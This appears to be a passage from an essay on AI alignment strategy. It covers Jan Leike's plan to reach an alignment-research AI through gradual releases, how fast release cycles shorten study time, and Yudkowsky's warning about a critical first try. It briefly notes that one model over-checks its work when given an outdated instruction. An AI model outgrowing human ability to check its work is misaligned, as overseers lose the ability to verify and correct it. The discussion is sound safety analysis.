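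Leike calls the measurement very imperfect and says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since they can read and understand what current models produce. He considers the problem of aligning models beyond human understanding unsolved. He hopes that people only need to align an AI as good as they are at alignment research, which could then help with the harder problem. They could reach that AI through gradual improvements. If he is right, what matters is how many releases remain before that research model, and its work should still be readable enough for people to check.

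However, progress from one release to the next isn't guaranteed. Six months after Leike's essay, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Even simple instructions can stop being useful from one model to the next. 新智元 notes that customers often told earlier Claude models to check their work, but Opus 5 already does so and checks too much if they keep the instruction.

The number of releases also matters less if nobody has time to study them. At 56-day intervals, a lab would release three more flagships during a six-month study of one. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5 for removal from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, 174 days after its release. Some discoveries take years however many models are available. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, notes that most neural networks used a poor mathematical function for decades before researchers adopted a simpler one that worked much better. He expects alignment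 researchers to face the first critical try with similarly poor methods.

People can partly choose how many trials they get. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* agrees with Yudkowsky that every plan relies on lessons from weaker systems, but argues that developers could make the steps smaller and test highly capable models in limited, survivable ways. It adds that most of this would require much less political and economic competition over AI. Even if competition didn't ease, splitting the same progress into more releases would increase the number of trials, but it wouldn't give researchers more time.
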